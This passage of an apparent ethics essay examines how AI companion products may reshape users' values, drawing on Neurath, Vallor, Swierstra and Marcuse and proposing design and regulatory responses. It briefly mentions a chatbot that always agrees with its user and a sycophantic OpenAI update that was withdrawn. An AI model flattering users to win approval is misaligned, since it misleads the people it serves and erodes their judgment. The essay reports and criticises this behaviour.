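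Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that the method fails even for ships, because shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in dock. Similarly, some repairs to a society's values may be too large for people to make with the values they have left. A society in which almost everyone had lost interest in human company might be unable to see what needed repair. But its members may still be able to compare their lives with those of people who live differently.

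Another of Neurath's arguments applies to the woman's two answers. He held that Robinson Crusoe needs a language others could share to connect yesterday's notes with today's, and that the Robinson of yesterday is related to the Robinson of today as Robinson is to Friday. Likewise, the woman in December can understand her January diary only in words her sister could also read. Her sister can therefore challenge her interpretation, and the woman isn't the sole authority on how she has changed.

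Neurath used the word pseudorationalism for the belief that calculation alone can settle a decision even when the people calculating lack the necessary insight. In his view, they then need an auxiliary motive, such as a convention, a further value or even drawing lots, because deciding may matter more than which option they pick. A legislator who can't rank January above December might plausibly choose the policy that is easier to undo. She should say openly that she is relying on an auxiliary motive, because otherwise a lobbyist could supply one and let her present it as a finding.

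In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Shannon Vallor argues that people can no longer predict the effects of technology well enough to rely on fixed rules. They should instead cultivate traits that help them choose well in unforeseen circumstances. She draws on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhist thought, and her list of twelve technomoral virtues includes honesty, self-control, humility, courage, care and flexibility. For example, a user of a companion chatbot who has self-control could enjoy it on some evenings and call her sister on others, and a user with humility would wonder why the chatbot always agreed with her.

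People acquire virtues by practice, but an AI may take over the practice. Someone whose AI companion never needs anything from her has fewer occasions to be patient. Vallor has herself warned of moral deskilling, so her proposal commits her to caring about how products are built as well as how users behave. Even so, a company can change its product in an afternoon, much faster than people can form virtues. Her approach seems better suited to educating engineers, officials and children than to protecting adults from products already on their phones.

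### Excuses, contentment and ownership

Accepting the problem as structural may excuse whatever happens. If people always change with their technology, a company can describe any change in its users as normal. Swierstra partly answers this by criticising promoters who argue that people were also shocked by trains and vaccination, and will get used to the next thing. He objects that this argument assumes morality always gives way to technology, when it can also resist. Yet he also writes that there is no reason to be concerned about technology's influence on morality, which is too strong. His examples show that the influence can improve morals, but not that it usually does. His advice is also of limited use because he never describes a case where the influence made morals worse.

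More disturbingly, contented users may be the ones a product has changed most. Swierstra briefly mentions the older fear that happy slaves have little inclination to revolt, and attributes it to the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse distinguished true needs from false ones, which he said powerful interests implant in people, who then experience them as their own. He thought that Americans recognised themselves in their cars and hi-fi sets, and so had no wish to change the society that supplied them. On his account, the companion user's happiness in December would be a sign that the product had given the user false needs.

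Marcuse's argument is hard to test because discontent would count as evidence against the system and contentment as evidence of its control over people. It also requires someone to decide which needs are true. Marcuse answered that individuals must ultimately decide this for themselves, but only when they are free to give their own answer, so others must judge when they are free. These criticisms don't defeat a more limited claim, that contentment is weak evidence of a product's merits when the maker has tuned the product to produce it. The legislator can accept that claim without calling the woman's happiness false.

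The company behind an AI companion has more power than the user, although the phrase "mutual shaping" suggests two parties of similar strength. The user can influence her companion by what she says to it, but the company decides what it remembers, what it costs and whether it exists next month. The company also profits if she comes to want more of it. Similarly, where the law forbade divorce, the spouse who controlled the money usually did better. Swierstra writes that if the partners learn from each other, it matters little who solves a problem. That would not hold if the partner solving the problem were also selling the product.

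Google Glass illustrates the omission. *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* treats it as a device for profiting from the biological, psychological and emotional data of wearers and the people they look at. A study could accurately describe how the meaning of privacy was changing without mentioning who stood to profit from the change. Mühlhoff (2025) argues in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* that AI ethics should ally itself with social philosophy and critical theories, the tradition Marcuse belonged to.

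Many defenders of co-production study ownership as one of the social relations involved, but a researcher can describe a system in terms of shaping and learning without asking about money. Anyone who reports that users and a system changed each other should also report who could have changed the system and who gained.

### Schools, laws and markets

Many things besides AI shape the people who judge them. Schools form the adults who later vote on schools, people often come to support a smoking ban after living under it for a year, and advertising has been teaching customers what to want for well over a century. If being shaped by something disqualified people from judging it, nobody could judge an education. AI may still be a special concern, because the usual ways of noticing and correcting a bad influence might work less well for it.

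Speed of adoption is a poor reason for thinking AI differs from earlier technologies, since television went from about one American home in ten in 1950 to nearly nine in ten by 1960. The speed at which AI can be revised is more unusual. A ministry that rewrites the curriculum waits years for the first pupils to finish it, while an AI company can change how millions of AI companions behave overnight. Fast revision also lets companies correct mistakes quickly, and OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update after three days.

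Personalisation makes an influence harder to inspect. Parents can read a school textbook and complain about it, and a statute uses the same words for everyone. Friends and priests adapt what they say to one listener, but each of them reaches few people. An AI companion adapts to every user in private, so two users who compared notes might find that it behaves very differently with each of them. But a conversation with software, unlike one with a priest, can leave a complete transcript. Researchers could learn a great deal from these transcripts if users agreed to share them.

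Schools and laws are quite unlike AI in how far they are optimised for approval, since neither depends on pleasing people from one minute to the next. Markets are much closer to AI, and the sceptic's case is strongest here because AI companies are businesses like any other. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A chatbot's developer can learn which sentence pleased which person and train the next version on that information, while a shop learns only roughly what customers liked from its sales.

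Control over schooling can be more concentrated than control over AI. A state with a single curriculum directs several hours of every child's day, far more than any AI company does. But thousands of teachers interpret the curriculum, and some of them quietly disagree with it. AI models reach their users without similar intermediaries. Voters can also remove a government over its schools, whereas a customer can only stop using a model, which gets harder as she grows attached to it.

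Finally, laws apply only within borders and school reforms don't reach older people, so there are usually people nearby whom the change has missed. AI products cross borders and reach all ages, so they could leave no such group. For now this difference is a forecast, since many people still don't use AI companions, even on a broad definition. Of these differences, it would do the most harm if it came true, because non-users provide the comparison needed to see how users' values have shifted.

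An AI companion thus combines an advertiser's motive, a confidant's access and a broadcaster's reach, none of which is new on its own. The comparison with schools and laws supports only the claim that people would find it harder to discover and undo a bad change in values caused by a companion. There is no good evidence yet that the combination changes people's values more than schooling does, and experiments have not so far shown any lasting changes in values.

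### Working from the inside

A design team that accepted the problem as structural would stop treating its list of values as a fixed specification. If a team building an AI companion listed "supports friendship" among its aims, it would also record what its members meant by friendship and whose opinions they had asked, and it would expect to revisit the entry. After release, it would collect complaints that fit none of its categories, like the complaint about an idle camera that did not fit a definition of privacy as control of data. It would also hear from people close to the users, such as sisters and flatmates, as well as the users themselves.

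Such a team would also try to explain why satisfaction was rising. It could show the same anonymous conversations to people in their first week with the companion and to people in their second year. If both groups prefer the newer version's replies, the product has probably improved. If only the second-year users do, their taste may have changed, or people who already had that taste may have been more likely to stay. The team could distinguish these explanations by having the same people rate the conversations in their first week and again in their second year.

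A regulator would first change what companies have to disclose before a launch. Besides hard impacts such as injury, a company would state which wants and abilities its product was likely to strengthen or weaken, and how its income would change if that happened. People with no stake in that income would measure these effects. The regulator would also avoid changing a rule and the way its effects are measured at the same time. If officials relaxed the limits on AI companions in the same year as they rewrote the official questions about loneliness, nobody could tell whether people had become less lonely or the meaning of loneliness had changed. Officials could ask the old questions alongside the new ones for several years to keep a basis for comparison.

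If the problem is structural, officials could not sensibly require an AI companion to leave its users' values entirely unchanged, since even joining a book club can change a person's values. They also would not have to postpone every rule until philosophers agreed on what friendship is. But a company whose product made its users want less contact with other people would still have to justify that change to people other than its customers, and it could not do so by arguing that all technologies change people.
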